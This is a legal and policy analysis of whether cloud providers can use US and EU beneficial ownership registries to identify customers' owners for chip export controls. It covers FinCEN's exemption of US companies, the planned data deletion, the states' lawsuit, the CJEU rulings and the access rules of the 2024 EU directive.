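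GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), a June report on access to the registry, gives the highest estimate of companies still covered, at about 124,000. Its footnote for that number cites only the estimates of 20,000 and 5,000 a year, which cannot add up to 124,000 in any reasonable period. GAO most likely took the number from FinCEN's nearly identical estimate for identifiers, which counts people rather than companies. FinCEN assumed that each new foreign company would have about eight people with identifiers and then added updates.

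The lowest figure is also a misreading. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against financial secrecy, argued in *FACT Comment on CTA Interim Final Rule* (2025) that the rule left "no more than 11,667" companies covered. That figure is the average number of first-time filers per year. It comes from adding 20,000 companies in the first year to 5,000 in each of three years, then dividing the total of 35,000 by three. Some law firms give the total as 20,000, but that estimate leaves out foreign companies that had filed in 2024.

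The registry itself allows a better estimate. It held about 15,000 reports from foreign companies in March 2026, so at most about 15,000 foreign companies can have filed in 2024. FinCEN expected another 25,000 the following year, which puts the total number of foreign companies covered between 25,000 and 40,000. If that is right, the rule exempted about 99.9 percent of the original 32.5 million companies.

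The same figures suggest that many foreign companies have not filed. FinCEN expected about 25,000 new filers in the year after the interim rule, but a year later the registry held only 15,000 foreign reports, including those from 2024. FinCEN may instead have overestimated how many such companies exist. The FACT Coalition quotes a lawyer at Perkins Coie who said her firm had probably reviewed thousands of entities for clients without finding a single foreign reporting company.

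Many more US companies filed before the exemption. The 16.4 million reports equal about half the number of companies that FinCEN originally expected to file, but some may be updates or corrections, so the share of companies that filed was probably lower. Almost all of these reports would no longer be required.

### The plan to delete existing reports

FinCEN intends to remove most of this information. Its *Final Rule* (2026), a set of questions and answers, describes a process to delete the details of anyone FinCEN reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because they gave a US passport or driver's license. The deletion also covers US companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. If FinCEN deletes those companies' reports in full, it will also lose the names of their foreign owners,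 which would matter most in an export control investigation.

FinCEN plans to delete US persons' details in a single sweep of the database and will work with the National Archives to comply with federal records law. It will not delete these details from filings made after February 10, 2027. It will not tell individual companies or owners when their information is gone, but Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues expect it to post a notice on its website once the deletion is complete (*FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*). It isn't publicly clear whether the deletion has begun.

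There is a good argument that the plan is illegal. David Lopez-Kurtz, a lawyer, points out in *Shall Be Maintained* (2026) that the CTA requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a reporting company terminates. For a company that still exists, the five years have not started. The Secretary can exempt companies from the part of the law that requires them to report, but FinCEN's duty to keep the reports is in a different part.

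The government could reply that an exempt company is no longer a "reporting company", so the duty to keep its information has lapsed. Lopez-Kurtz answers that the law required the information when the company filed it, and a later exemption does not change that. The government could also rely on a broader power to grant exemptions from anti-money-laundering requirements. Lopez-Kurtz objects that agencies normally use such a power to relieve the businesses they regulate, and that if the Treasury could use it to exempt itself, it could escape almost any duty Congress gave it under the same laws.

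Another problem for FinCEN is that it made neither argument in the final rule. It cited privacy, information security and public trust as reasons for the deletion, but no legal authority. Courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so it may be too late for FinCEN to supply better ones. Bills in both houses of Congress would order FinCEN to delete the data. This may suggest that their sponsors doubt FinCEN already has the power to do so, though Lopez-Kurtz concedes that the bills aren't conclusive.

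### The states' lawsuit

Twenty-one states, led by Oregon and Illinois, sued the Treasury and FinCEN in federal court in Oregon on October 27, 2026. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) summarizes the complaint, in which the states argue that FinCEN has in effect repealed the CTA by regulation. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains that they want the court to cancel both the interim and final rules and to stop the deletion, which they say would violate federal record-keeping requirements. No ruling appears to have followed.

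The main question is how far the Secretary's exemption power extends. The Treasury can point out that the law refers to any "class of entities" without limiting the size of a class, and that the Secretary made the required findings and got the required agreement. The states can reply that Congress would hardly have written 23 specific exemptions if it meant to let the Treasury exempt almost everyone else. GAO's finding that the interim rule contained no analysis of usefulness may help the states, although FinCEN had another chance to explain its reasoning in the final rule.

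The claim about deletion is more urgent. If the states won after FinCEN had deleted the reports, the court could restore the duty to file but not the data, and millions of companies would have to file again. A cloud provider should not plan on the states winning or losing. Even a complete victory for the states would mean new deadlines and probably an appeal, so a full registry is unlikely to return soon.

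### New York's law

New York passed its own LLC Transparency Act in 2023. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, and created a database of LLC owners for government and law enforcement. State officials told GAO that such information could help them identify problem landlords, tax evaders and employers who underpay their workers.

However, New York's law uses the CTA's definition of a reporting company, including any changes FinCEN makes to it. When FinCEN exempted US companies, the state law stopped covering them too. It now applies only to LLCs formed in a foreign country and registered to do business in New York. These companies already have to report to FinCEN, so the state database adds very little.

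Other states have not filled the gap in the US registry's coverage. Bills to collect beneficial ownership information failed in California and Maryland, and a Massachusetts bill was still under study in September 2025. A few states ask some companies about large owners in their ordinary filings, but no central database combines these records.

### What is left for a cloud provider

Whether a customer's owners appear in the registry now depends on where the customer was formed, whether it registered in a US state, and whether its owners are American. The table assumes that no other exemption applies.

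| Customer | What it must report to FinCEN |
|---|---|
| Delaware company with a foreign owner | Nothing |
| Delaware company with an American owner | Nothing |
| Singaporean company that has not registered in any US state | Nothing |
| Singaporean company registered in California, with a foreign owner | Its own details and the owner's |
| Singaporean company registered in California, with an American owner | Its own details only |

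The first row shows the most serious gap. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required an identity check for a Delaware company with a foreign owner but not for one with only American owners. The registry exempts both. Anna Vale could form a Delaware company and rent servers through it without having to report her ownership to FinCEN.

The third row may describe more customers. A foreign company that rents computing power over the internet may have no office or staff in the United States and no reason to register there. The original registry would not have covered it either, so restoring the 2022 rule would not require, for instance, a Singaporean shell company renting chips in Malaysia to report its owners.

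Even the entries that remain are easy to misread. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* notes that a foreign company whose only beneficial owners are American must still file a report about itself, but leaves the owners out. If an American owns 70 percent of a foreign company and a Singaporean owns 30 percent, the report names only the Singaporean and doesn't give the size of the stake, so the minority owner can look like the sole owner.

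The registry is also poorly suited to the export rules that depend on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters. A foreign company reports the country where it was formed, which would identify a customer formed in China. But a company with its main office abroad gives FinCEN the address from which it does business in the United States, so its report may not show where it or its parent has its headquarters.

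## Who may query the US registry

A cloud provider may not search FinCEN's registry. The CTA makes the data confidential and lists who may receive it, and the only private firms on the list are financial institutions. Even banks have not been able to use the registry. FinCEN planned to give them access last and had not yet done so when GAO audited the program in June 2026. Banks still learn who owns a corporate customer mainly by asking the customer.

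### Government agencies

FinCEN may disclose ownership information outside the Treasury only when a recipient named in the CTA requests it. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023), usually called the access rule, sets out the detailed conditions.

Federal agencies have the widest access. Any agency qualifies if it needs the data for national security, intelligence or law enforcement work. The securities regulator, for example, can search the registry when it investigates a fraud but not for a routine inspection of a broker. Each agency must first sign an agreement with FinCEN, set up secure storage and train its staff. Its head must certify twice a year that its procedures comply, and the agency must give specific reasons for every request. Its staff can then search the database themselves and see a company's past reports as well as its current one. Past reports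 could show that a company had replaced its owner shortly before it applied for a license.

State, local and tribal law enforcement agencies also need a court's authorization. FinCEN proposed that they submit a copy of a court order and a written justification with each request. Commenters objected that the CTA required neither and that the paperwork would slow investigations. Under the final rule, an agency only has to certify that a court has authorized the request and describe what the court allowed it to seek. A judge, magistrate or court clerk can give the authorization, but being a lawyer does not entitle a prosecutor to give it.

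Foreign authorities must request filings through a US federal agency. The request has to fall under a treaty or similar agreement. If none is available, it has to come from a "trusted foreign country". FinCEN declined to publish a list of trusted countries and decides case by case, with the State Department's agreement. Police in Singapore investigating a shell company could therefore ask for its US filing, but a data center operator there could not.

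Bank supervisors may see only what FinCEN has already given to an institution they supervise, so they have nothing to look at until banks start using the registry.

Treasury employees can see the data if their duties require it, including for tax administration and sanctions investigations. GAO found that 104 FinCEN staff and contractors had access in June 2025. Most kept the system running or answered questions about it, and only eight used it to investigate possible violations of anti-money-laundering law.

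### Banks and other financial institutions

Financial institutions were to get much narrower access than federal agencies. The rule requires a bank to obtain and document a company's consent before requesting its data, and to certify that consent with each request. Under FinCEN's plan, the bank would enter details such as the company's name and tax number and receive a transcript of the company's current entry. It could not browse the database, search for everything a particular person owned, or see past entries. The bank also may not store the data in China or Russia or make it available to anyone there.

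FinCEN first proposed that banks could use the data only to comply with the CDD rule, which requires them to identify the owners of corporate customers. One commenter said that banks would probably not use the database under that limit, since they rely on ownership information for many other checks. FinCEN relented, and the final rule lets financial institutions use the data to comply with any legal requirement designed to counter money laundering or terrorist financing or to protect national security, if they reasonably need ownership information to do so. Banks still can't use the data to find new clients or price loans.

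FinCEN gives applying OFAC's 50 percent rule for sanctions as one example of a permitted use. The registry would be of limited help because companies do not report how much each owner holds. A bank might learn that a sanctioned person was one of a customer's owners but not whether that person owned at least half of it.

The CTA allows but does not require FinCEN to give financial institutions access. FinCEN decided to begin with those the CDD rule covers: banks, credit unions, securities brokers, mutual funds and some commodities firms. Casinos and money transmitters are eligible in principle, but FinCEN wanted more time to assess their data security, which is subject to less uniform standards.

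Commenters asked FinCEN to extend access to land title agents, campaign groups, journalists and others. FinCEN declined to add any new category, noting that the CTA does not provide for disclosure to journalists, campaign groups or the public. None of the requests that FinCEN describes concerned cloud providers, and the access rule did not include them. Five weeks after FinCEN published the rule, BIS, which is part of a different department, proposed that cloud providers verify the beneficial owners of their foreign customers.

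### Why a cloud provider falls outside

Suppose customer C, the Singaporean company in the earlier example, has registered in California and filed a report with FinCEN. Its cloud provider wants to see the report.

The provider is not a public authority, so it would have to qualify as a financial institution. FinCEN's general definition of that term covers banks, securities and commodities firms, money services businesses, casinos and a few other types of business, but not businesses that rent out computers.

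The access rule covers only requirements that a financial institution needs ownership information to meet. Within that limit it defines permitted purposes broadly, and complying with export controls might qualify because they protect national security. A bank could therefore perhaps use the registry to avoid financing an illegal chip sale, but the cloud provider renting out the chips could not use it to avoid the same violation.

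C's consent would not give the provider access either, because consent is only an extra condition that financial institutions must meet. C could give the provider a copy of its filing, but the provider would then be relying on a document from the customer it was trying to check.

A technology group that owned a bank also could not get around the restriction by passing the bank's results to its cloud business. Under eCFR's *Availability of beneficial ownership information reported under this part*, the bank's staff may share the data only within the same institution, with its contractors and agents, or with its regulators. FinCEN would have to authorize any other sharing.

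A cloud provider could not get registry information by buying it from a data company. Banks may hire such companies to search the registry, but FinCEN forbids the companies to reuse the results in products for other clients. Commercial ownership databases should therefore contain nothing from the registry.

FinCEN designed the registry as a cloud-based system, so a cloud company may be storing its own customers' ownership records without being allowed to consult them.

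### What an agency could tell a provider

If the provider cannot search the registry, it might ask an agency that can. BIS is the obvious choice because it enforces the export rules, which very likely counts as both national security and law enforcement activity. With an agreement in place, BIS could look up C as part of an investigation.

BIS would have trouble sharing the answer with the provider. Anyone who receives data from FinCEN may use it only for the purpose for which FinCEN disclosed it and, with a few exceptions, may not share it. Agency staff can share it with colleagues working on the same matter, the Justice Department, or a court and the parties to a case, but no exception covers a company checking what its customer has told it. Even confirming that the names on the provider's form matched the registry would probably count as disclosure, because it would reveal what C had reported.

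Anyone, including an official, who knowingly discloses registry data without authorization faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day and a criminal penalty of up to $250,000 or five years in prison. The criminal maximums rise to $500,000 and ten years if the person is also breaking another law or the disclosure is part of a larger pattern of illegal activity.

BIS could still act on what it found, for instance by refusing an export license or by using the entry as a lead to look elsewhere for evidence of C's ownership that it was free to share. This might eventually protect the provider, but not in time to help it decide whether to open C's account.

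One flexible provision of the access rule lets FinCEN authorize recipients to disclose data in other circumstances, case by case or through general guidance, if this furthers one of the purposes for which the rule allows access. On its face, this could let BIS answer a provider's question as part of its national security work. FinCEN seems to have had something narrower in mind, since its examples include joint investigations by several agencies. It also rejected a suggestion that recipients be free to pass data to federal agencies whenever they judged this to be in the public interest, calling the idea too vague and subjective. Given this caution about sharing data within the government, FinCEN seems unlikely to start sharing it with private companies unless Congress or the White House pushes it to.

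### How access worked in practice

FinCEN planned to open the registry in five phases between spring 2024 and spring 2025. It hardly got past the first.

| Phase | Who would get access | Progress by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | A pilot group of federal agencies | Six joined and three left |
| II | Treasury offices, and federal agencies that already had access to FinCEN's other data | One agreement signed |
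| III and IV | Other federal agencies, state, local and tribal agencies, and foreign authorities | Delayed |
| V | Financial institutions and their supervisors | Delayed |

The six pilot agencies were the FBI, the Secret Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security Investigations, and the investigative arms of the tax and postal services. Their searches increased from June to September 2024, fell sharply in October and generally stayed low through March 2026, when GAO's figures end.

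FinCEN officials attributed the decline to the court orders that paused the reporting deadlines, FinCEN's later extension of those deadlines, and the March 2025 exemption of US companies. These events may explain why searches stayed low, but they cannot explain the original drop, because the first order came in December 2024. The number of agencies with access was also growing, with two of the six joining after October. Perhaps the early users tried the system over the summer and found little in it, since most companies had until January 2025 to file. GAO does not give a separate explanation for October.

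The postal inspectors ended their agreement in June 2025 and the tax investigators in July, although FinCEN said both might return once it had finalized the exemption. The FBI's agreement expired in February 2026 and was not renewed. Because of the low use and these departures, there is little practical experience to show how useful the registry could be. They don't prove that ownership data is useless to investigators, because the agencies were testing a database that many companies had not yet filed with and that the government then decided to stop filling.

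In the second phase, FinCEN began accepting requests in September 2024, paused in December because of the lawsuits, and resumed in spring 2025. By August 2025, it was processing requests from 22 federal agencies, half of which were offices of inspectors general, which investigate waste and fraud inside government departments. FinCEN largely stopped again in December 2025 while it worked on the final exemption.

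By the end of March 2026, FinCEN had completed only one second-phase agreement, with the Treasury's Office of Investment Security. That office reviews foreign investment in American businesses for national security risks, so a registry confined to foreign companies may still be of some use to it. BIS, the agency best placed to use the data against disguised chip customers, was not one of the pilot agencies and had no second-phase agreement, so it could not search the registry at that point.

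Banks were due to get access to the registry in the fifth phase. FinCEN told GAO in December 2025 that the timing of the remaining phases depended on when it finalized the exemption. It finalized the exemption in August 2026, but there is no sign that it has since opened the registry to banks.

### What banks do instead

The CDD rule dates from 2016, years before the registry existed. It applies an ownership test and a control test. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), a bank must collect each beneficial owner's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or other permitted identification number, and then verify the owner's identity.

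The bank has to check that the people the customer names as owners are who they claim to be, but it does not have to prove that they own the company. The rule lets it rely on the customer's account of who its owners are unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on that account. If Brightwater, the shell company in the first example, named the lawyer as its owner and supplied his genuine passport, the bank could verify his identity without learning about Anna Vale.

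The registry was supposed to give banks something to compare with the customer's answer. The CTA required FinCEN to revise the CDD rule to account for banks' access to the registry and remove unnecessary duplication. FinCEN put banks in the last phase partly so that they could adapt to the registry and the revised rule at the same time. When the revision stalled, FinCEN lost its main reason for giving banks access on any particular date. It missed its January 1, 2025 deadline for proposing the changes (DLA Piper, 2026), and GAO found that it still had not begun the rulemaking in June 2026.

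Even if FinCEN had opened the registry on schedule, the access rule would not have required banks to use it or to report differences between an entry and what a customer told them.

Meanwhile, FinCEN relaxed the existing checks. Since February 13, 2026, banks have generally not had to repeat them for each new account. Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions* describes complaints that banks were repeatedly collecting the same information. FinCEN concluded that dropping the repeated checks was unlikely to undermine the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government.

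This is a sensible saving for a company whose ownership never changes. But a bank may take longer to notice when a company has changed hands, since a quiet sale of shares may give it no reason to check again. Troutman suggests that institutions consider whether their own risks justify keeping their stricter practices.

FinCEN proposed changes to the CDD rule in November 2026 and is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Until it adopts a final version, banks will keep following the 2016 rule with the February relief.

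A cloud provider that asks C to list its owners is therefore doing much the same thing as C's bank. The bank has some advantages: the law requires it to ask, it collects identification numbers that help distinguish people with the same name, and government examiners check its procedures. But if C has given its bank a false name and a genuine passport, C can give the provider the same name and passport, and neither the bank nor the provider can check them against C's entry in the registry.

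## The EU registers: the end of public access and who may look now

A cloud provider has a better chance of seeing a register entry in the EU than in the United States, but it has to apply. The Court of Justice struck down unrestricted public access on November 22, 2022. Most people outside government and the regulated professions must now show a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering, the crimes that generate the money, or terrorist financing. A provider about to sign a contract with a company can probably show such an interest, but not if its only concern is American chip export rules.

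### Why the EU opened its registers

The 2015 directive that created the registers left member states to decide what counted as a legitimate interest, and some set a demanding standard. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* describes how Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, a German tax justice group, asked Germany's register in 2018 about three entities it suspected of tax avoidance and money laundering. The group eventually got the information, but in one case a two-page explanation of its reasons was not enough, and in another the register asked for a journalist's ID, although the group's request was unrelated to a media investigation.

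The recitals of the 2018 directive, quoted in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2022), give the lawmakers' reasons for dropping this condition. Public access would let the press and campaign groups scrutinize entries, and let anyone considering business with a company learn who owned it. Criminals might also avoid companies whose owners everyone could see. To limit the intrusion on owners' privacy, member states could charge a fee, make users register online, and hide the details of owners at risk of crimes such as kidnapping or blackmail.

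The purpose of the registers was to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. The recitals also mention greater confidence in financial markets, but only as a side effect. This narrow purpose still limits what a cloud provider can use the registers for.

### The 2022 ruling

Luxembourg's register was open to the public, but its administrator, Luxembourg Business Registers, could restrict access to an entry in exceptional circumstances. It refused requests to do so from a company called Sovim and from the beneficial owner of a real estate company, known in the case as WM. Both went to court. The Luxembourg District Court thought disclosure might put owners' fundamental rights at disproportionate risk, so it asked the Court of Justice whether the 2018 rule was valid.

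The Court began with the harm to owners. Register entries identify individuals, so showing them to everyone affects the rights to respect for private life and to protection of personal data, both guaranteed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court considered this interference serious regardless of what anyone later did with the information, according to *CJEU*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim. PwC's *EU money laundering directive* explains that it was serious because a potentially unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances and, once the data were public, anyone could keep them and pass them on.

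A serious interference can still be lawful if it is justified. The Court accepted that the rule had a proper legal basis and left the essence of both rights intact. It also accepted that preventing money laundering and terrorist financing was a legitimate aim, and that public access could help achieve it.

The Court struck down the rule because it went further than strictly necessary. It compared the rule with the 2015 version, which had the same aim but gave access only to people with a legitimate interest. The Court did not accept that any difficulty in defining that term in detail justified giving everyone access.

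The Court also found that the rule did not strike a fair balance between fighting crime and protecting owners. Member states could require users to register and could grant exemptions to owners at risk, but both safeguards were optional. In the Court's view, they did not protect owners effectively against abuse of their data.

The Court could have ruled differently. Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, who advised it on the case, thought dropping the legitimate interest condition was strictly necessary, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice Advocate General validates EU law on public access*. He objected mainly to a different provision, which let member states publish additional data without clearly specifying which data.

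The ruling struck down the duty to open registers to everyone. It exposed governments that had opened theirs because of the directive to the same privacy challenge, though it did not directly close any register. Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly restricted access. Luxembourg then let users back in by group, starting with professionals who have anti-money-laundering duties, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss Prussen. The Luxembourg Press Council was to manage access for the country's journalists, and others with a legitimate interest had to wait.

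### The campaigners' reply

Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, called the ruling a major setback. It argued that the benefits of public access had only just begun to show and that the authorities could not uncover every abuse themselves. Journalists and activists had exposed schemes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The organization pointed out that the Court itself had recognized a legitimate interest for the press and for civil society groups that work against money laundering. It wanted lawmakers to let these groups search whole registers without justifying each request, because case-by-case decisions would be slow and officials could abuse them. After the ruling, Malta rejected requests from at least one media organization and one campaign group. In Cyprus, journalists paid the fee and still could not find out who owned the companies they were investigating.

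These examples show that a right to apply can be of little use if officials have wide discretion, though they don't show how often officials refused access. Requiring a justification for each company works badly for investigations, because an investigator may not know which company to ask about until after searching the register. The requirement is less of a problem for a cloud provider, which already knows the name of the customer it wants to check.

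The campaigners also suggested giving public access a different legal basis. Ownership data has uses beyond fighting money laundering, and Estonia and Latvia had already opened their registers under other laws. This might get around the ruling, since the Court had considered only the purpose in the anti-money-laundering directive. But a government would still have to show that its new purpose justified letting everyone see the data.

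### A later ruling accepts limited access

The Court returned to the subject on May 21, 2026, in a case about Italian trust mandates. Under a trust mandate, a client hands assets to a trust company, which manages them in its own name while the client still owns them. An outsider sees only the trust company, much as someone reading Corran's shareholder list would see the lawyer and not Anna Vale. Italy treated these mandates as similar to trusts and required trust companies to report the people behind them. Several companies challenged this.

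Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, explains that the Court upheld the access rules. The rules interfered with privacy and data protection, but unlike the rule the Court had struck down in 2022, they limited access to people who could show a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, terrorist financing or related crimes. They also allowed exemptions for owners who would face serious and disproportionate risks. The Court found that scrutiny by people with such an interest added useful oversight to the work of authorities and obliged entities.

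The Court of Justice ruled against Italy on one point. Italian chambers of commerce decide whether to exempt an owner from disclosure, and a court can review a refusal, but that court could not order the chamber to keep the data private during the review. The Court of Justice held that the reviewing court must have this power. Without it, winning the case would do an owner little good, because others could already have seen the information.

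The ruling concerned trusts and similar arrangements under the older directive. Since the Court contrasted these rules with the 2022 case, it would very likely accept a legitimate interest condition for company registers too. It has not yet decided whether every group that the 2024 directive admits, including companies' prospective business partners, should qualify.

### Who may look under the 2024 directive

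The European Parliament and the Council of the EU set the current access rules in Directive 2024/1640, usually called the sixth Anti-Money Laundering Directive. Member states had until July 10, 2025 to restore the legitimate interest condition in its basic form, and until July 10, 2026 to adopt the detailed rules on access. Most of the remaining provisions are due in July 2027.

Article 11 covers access by authorities and obliged entities. Financial intelligence units, police, prosecutors, tax authorities and the agencies that implement EU sanctions get immediate, unfiltered and free access, and the register must not alert the company. EU bodies such as the European Public Prosecutor's Office and the anti-fraud office have the same access. Export control agencies aren't listed separately, so an agency that only licenses exports might not qualify.

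Obliged entities, such as banks, must get timely access to the registers when they carry out checks on customers. Member states may charge them a fee that covers the cost of running the register. When a company reports that it has no identifiable beneficial owner, a bank can see the company's statement and reasons only if the bank reports a discrepancy or proves that it has tried to identify the owners itself.

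Article 12 covers everyone else. It lists ten groups deemed to have a legitimate interest and requires member states to admit others case by case if they can show an interest in preventing money laundering, its underlying crimes or terrorist financing. The table shows the groups that matter most for checking companies.

| Who is asking | What they must show | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, campaign groups and academics whose work is connected with fighting money laundering | What they do | Basic details, past owners and a description of the ownership structure |
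| Foreign authorities that fight money laundering | That they need the data for a specific case | The same |
| Foreign businesses with anti-money-laundering duties | That they need the data to check a customer | Basic details |
| People or companies likely to do business with the company | What they do, their link to the company and their wish to avoid money laundering or related crimes | Basic details |
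| Firms that sell anti-money-laundering products | A need for the data under a contract with an obliged entity or authority | Basic details, for use only in products for those clients |

The other groups are public authorities, such as those that register companies, award public contracts or distribute EU funds. The basic details are the beneficial owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality, and the nature and extent of their interest in the company. Users also see a warning if the company or one of its owners is under EU financial sanctions, or if a sanctioned person or entity controls the company. Another warning appears while the register is resolving a discrepancy report.

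BIS would have trouble using these rules to investigate a European customer, even though it is a government agency. Foreign authorities qualify only if they are counterparts of the EU's anti-money-laundering authorities and need the data to combat money laundering. FinCEN or the Justice Department might qualify in a money laundering case, but an export licensing purpose alone would not be enough.

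### Applications, time limits and exemptions

Under Article 13, register staff verify the applicant's identity and occupation. Unless the applicant is a journalist, campaign group or academic, staff also look at its connection with the company. An applicant approved in one member state can use that approval as proof of its occupation in another, but it must still show its link to each new company.

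*Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024), Springlex's copy of Article 13 with the final dates, shows that since November 10, 2026, registers have had to answer requests within 12 working days. They can take another 12 working days if requests suddenly surge, 12 more if the surge continues, and seven more if they need further information. With all these extensions, an applicant could wait 43 working days, or more than eight weeks.

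Successful applicants receive a certificate that lasts three years, and registers must answer their later requests within seven working days. That response time would suit a provider negotiating a large contract over several weeks, but not one that lets customers open an account in minutes. Registers may charge for access, but only enough to cover the cost of maintaining and supplying the data.

Registers can refuse an application only for the reasons listed in Article 13, such as missing documents or a failure to show a legitimate interest. Another is a reasonable suspicion that the applicant will use the data for a purpose unconnected with preventing money laundering, the underlying crimes or terrorist financing. Registers must explain a refusal, and the applicant can challenge it. If a reason for refusal comes to light later, they can revoke access.

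Under Article 15, member states must let owners apply to have some or all of their details hidden if disclosure would expose them to a disproportionate risk of fraud, kidnapping, blackmail, violence or similar harm, or if they are children or lack legal capacity. An exemption can hide the details from the public and banks, but not from the authorities, so a blank entry isn't proof of wrongdoing.

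The register may not alert a company when a business searches for it, but it keeps a record of who has looked and must be able to tell a beneficial owner who asks who has seen their data. The directive protects the identity of journalists and campaign groups but not that of prospective business partners, so Anna Vale could find out that a cloud provider had looked her up.

### What happened when people applied

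Many governments were slow to adopt the new rules. After the July 2025 deadline, the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 11 member states that had not fully reported how they had put the first set of access rules into national law, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. Incomplete reporting does not necessarily mean that a country gave no access. By September 2025, 14 member states had some form of access based on legitimate interest, up from nine a year after the ruling.

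Transparency International tried to obtain data in all 14. Its applications should have been easy to approve, since the Court had specifically recognized that groups fighting money laundering have a legitimate interest. The table shows some of the results.

| Country | What happened | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Immediate access | None |
| Belgium | Answer in under a week | None |
| France | Access after about 20 days | None |
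| Austria | Access after about 20 days | €4 per extract |
| Spain | Access after about six months, for the organization's Spanish branch | None yet |
| Hungary | Refusal after four months | About €3.80 per extract |
| Ireland | Refusal | None |
| Germany | No answer to a request from March 2025 | €1.65 per extract, plus tax |

Nearly all the online portals required a national or EU electronic identity, which shut out many applicants from other parts of the world. Spain's electronic login did not work, and Italy's electronic ID was out of service when the organization tried to use it. Lithuania asked anyone applying for general access to complete a form with more than 20 questions about their legitimate interest. Cost was rarely the main obstacle, although Finland charged €200 for a general access agreement.

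The reasons for the two refusals would affect a cloud provider differently. Hungary required proof of a close legal, ownership, business or family link to the company, and a provider with a draft contract might have met that test more easily than a campaign group. Ireland gave access only to information about companies that had links to convicted people or held assets in high-risk countries, so a provider checking an ordinary new customer would probably not have qualified.

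When the applicants got data, it was usually enough to identify an owner. But Spain did not give the size of the owner's interest, and France gave the owner's country of residence but not their nationality. No register provided information on past ownership.

The test took place before the July 2026 deadline for countries to implement the detailed access rules, which should remove some of the obstacles. For instance, a register can no longer demand a criminal conviction if its country has implemented the directive properly. But the 12-day limit has applied for less than a month, so it's too early to tell whether registers are meeting it.

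National rules keep changing. Czechia closed its register to the general public in December 2025, and Estonia and Malta changed their access rules in July 2026. So a provider should check the current rules in the country where its customer was formed rather than rely on an older survey. The provider's own location matters less, because companies file where they are formed.

### Is a cloud provider an obliged entity?

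The simplest way for a provider to get access would be to count as an obliged entity, but Regulation 2024/1624 does not list cloud providers or data centers as obliged entities. The list includes banks and other financial institutions, auditors, tax advisers, many lawyers, estate agents, casinos, crowdfunding platforms, dealers in precious metals and, under the newest rules, football agents.

A cloud provider could still become an obliged entity through another business. If it also ran a payment company, for example, that company might be a financial institution with its own access to the registers. But that access would be for checking the payment company's customers, not everyone who rents servers from the same corporate group.

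A member state can extend some or all of the anti-money-laundering rules to another industry. Under Article 3 of the directive, it must notify the Commission and show that the industry is exposed to money laundering or terrorist financing. It then normally waits six months while the Commission considers whether the measure is justified and whether to propose EU-wide action instead. A government worried only about advanced chips reaching China would struggle to show this exposure, because it would need evidence that criminals were using cloud services to launder money.

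Providers might not welcome the change, because they would gain access to the registers but also take on much of the work that banks now do. Obliged entities must check their customers' owners before doing business with them, monitor the relationship, and report discrepancies in the register within 14 days of finding them.

### Could a provider qualify as a prospective business partner?

A provider that isn't an obliged entity can still apply under Article 12 as a company "likely to enter into a transaction" with the customer. The European Parliament and Council of the EU say in the recitals that transactions include buying and selling services, which should cover renting out servers. *Legitimate interest 2.0* notes that in 2022 the Court of Justice thought that people wanting to know who owns a company they are dealing with could have a legitimate interest.

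Suppose Anna Vale's Brightwater is a Luxembourg company and wants to rent servers in Ireland. The provider could show Luxembourg's register that its business is renting out servers and send Brightwater's order as evidence of its connection to Brightwater. It would be harder to show the required reason for the request, which is to prevent any link between the deal and money laundering, terrorist financing or a "predicate offence", meaning a crime that produces the money being laundered.

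Some of a provider's ordinary concerns fit this well, such as a suspicion that Brightwater is paying with the proceeds of fraud or that its owner wants the servers for hacking. The EU's 2018 directive on the crime of money laundering lists cybercrime as a predicate offence. The registers may therefore be more useful against the hackers who prompted the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal than against companies trying to get around chip controls.

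The US remote-access rule is a poor reason for requesting access to an EU register. It is not a crime for a company to have its headquarters in Shanghai, and EU law does not generally prohibit renting computers to a Chinese-owned company. The provider would be concerned with whether the chips in its data center needed an American license, not with where the customer's money came from. If it gave only this reason, the authority running the register could refuse the application for lack of a legitimate interest or because the data would serve an unrelated purpose.

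Suspected sanctions evasion can support a request for access in some cases. A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states to treat serious violations of EU sanctions as crimes and adds them to the list of predicate offences. If the provider suspects that a Russian businessman on the EU sanctions list secretly owns Brightwater, it has a much stronger case for access. A listing only on the US Entity List does not strengthen the case in this way, because US trade restrictions are not EU sanctions.

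| The provider's concern | Is it likely to support access? |
|---|---|
| The customer may be paying with stolen money | Yes |
| The owner may use the servers for hacking | Probably |
| A person under EU sanctions may own the customer | Probably |
| A company on the US Entity List may own the customer | Not by itself |
| The customer's parent may have its headquarters in Shanghai | Not by itself |

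The position on breaches of the EU's own export controls is less clear. The 2018 directive covers the proceeds of any offence with a maximum prison sentence of more than one year, and a serious export violation may qualify under national law. A provider would have to identify the particular offence it feared, and whether that offence qualified could vary between countries.

A provider may want to avoid criminal money and also need to comply with export rules. The directive does not say how registers should treat such a mixed purpose. A provider that sought access over money laundering concerns and then noticed a suspicious Chinese connection could hardly be expected to ignore it. But a provider that routinely used money laundering as a pretext for export checks would risk losing access and might also breach data protection law, which restricts the use of personal data for new purposes.

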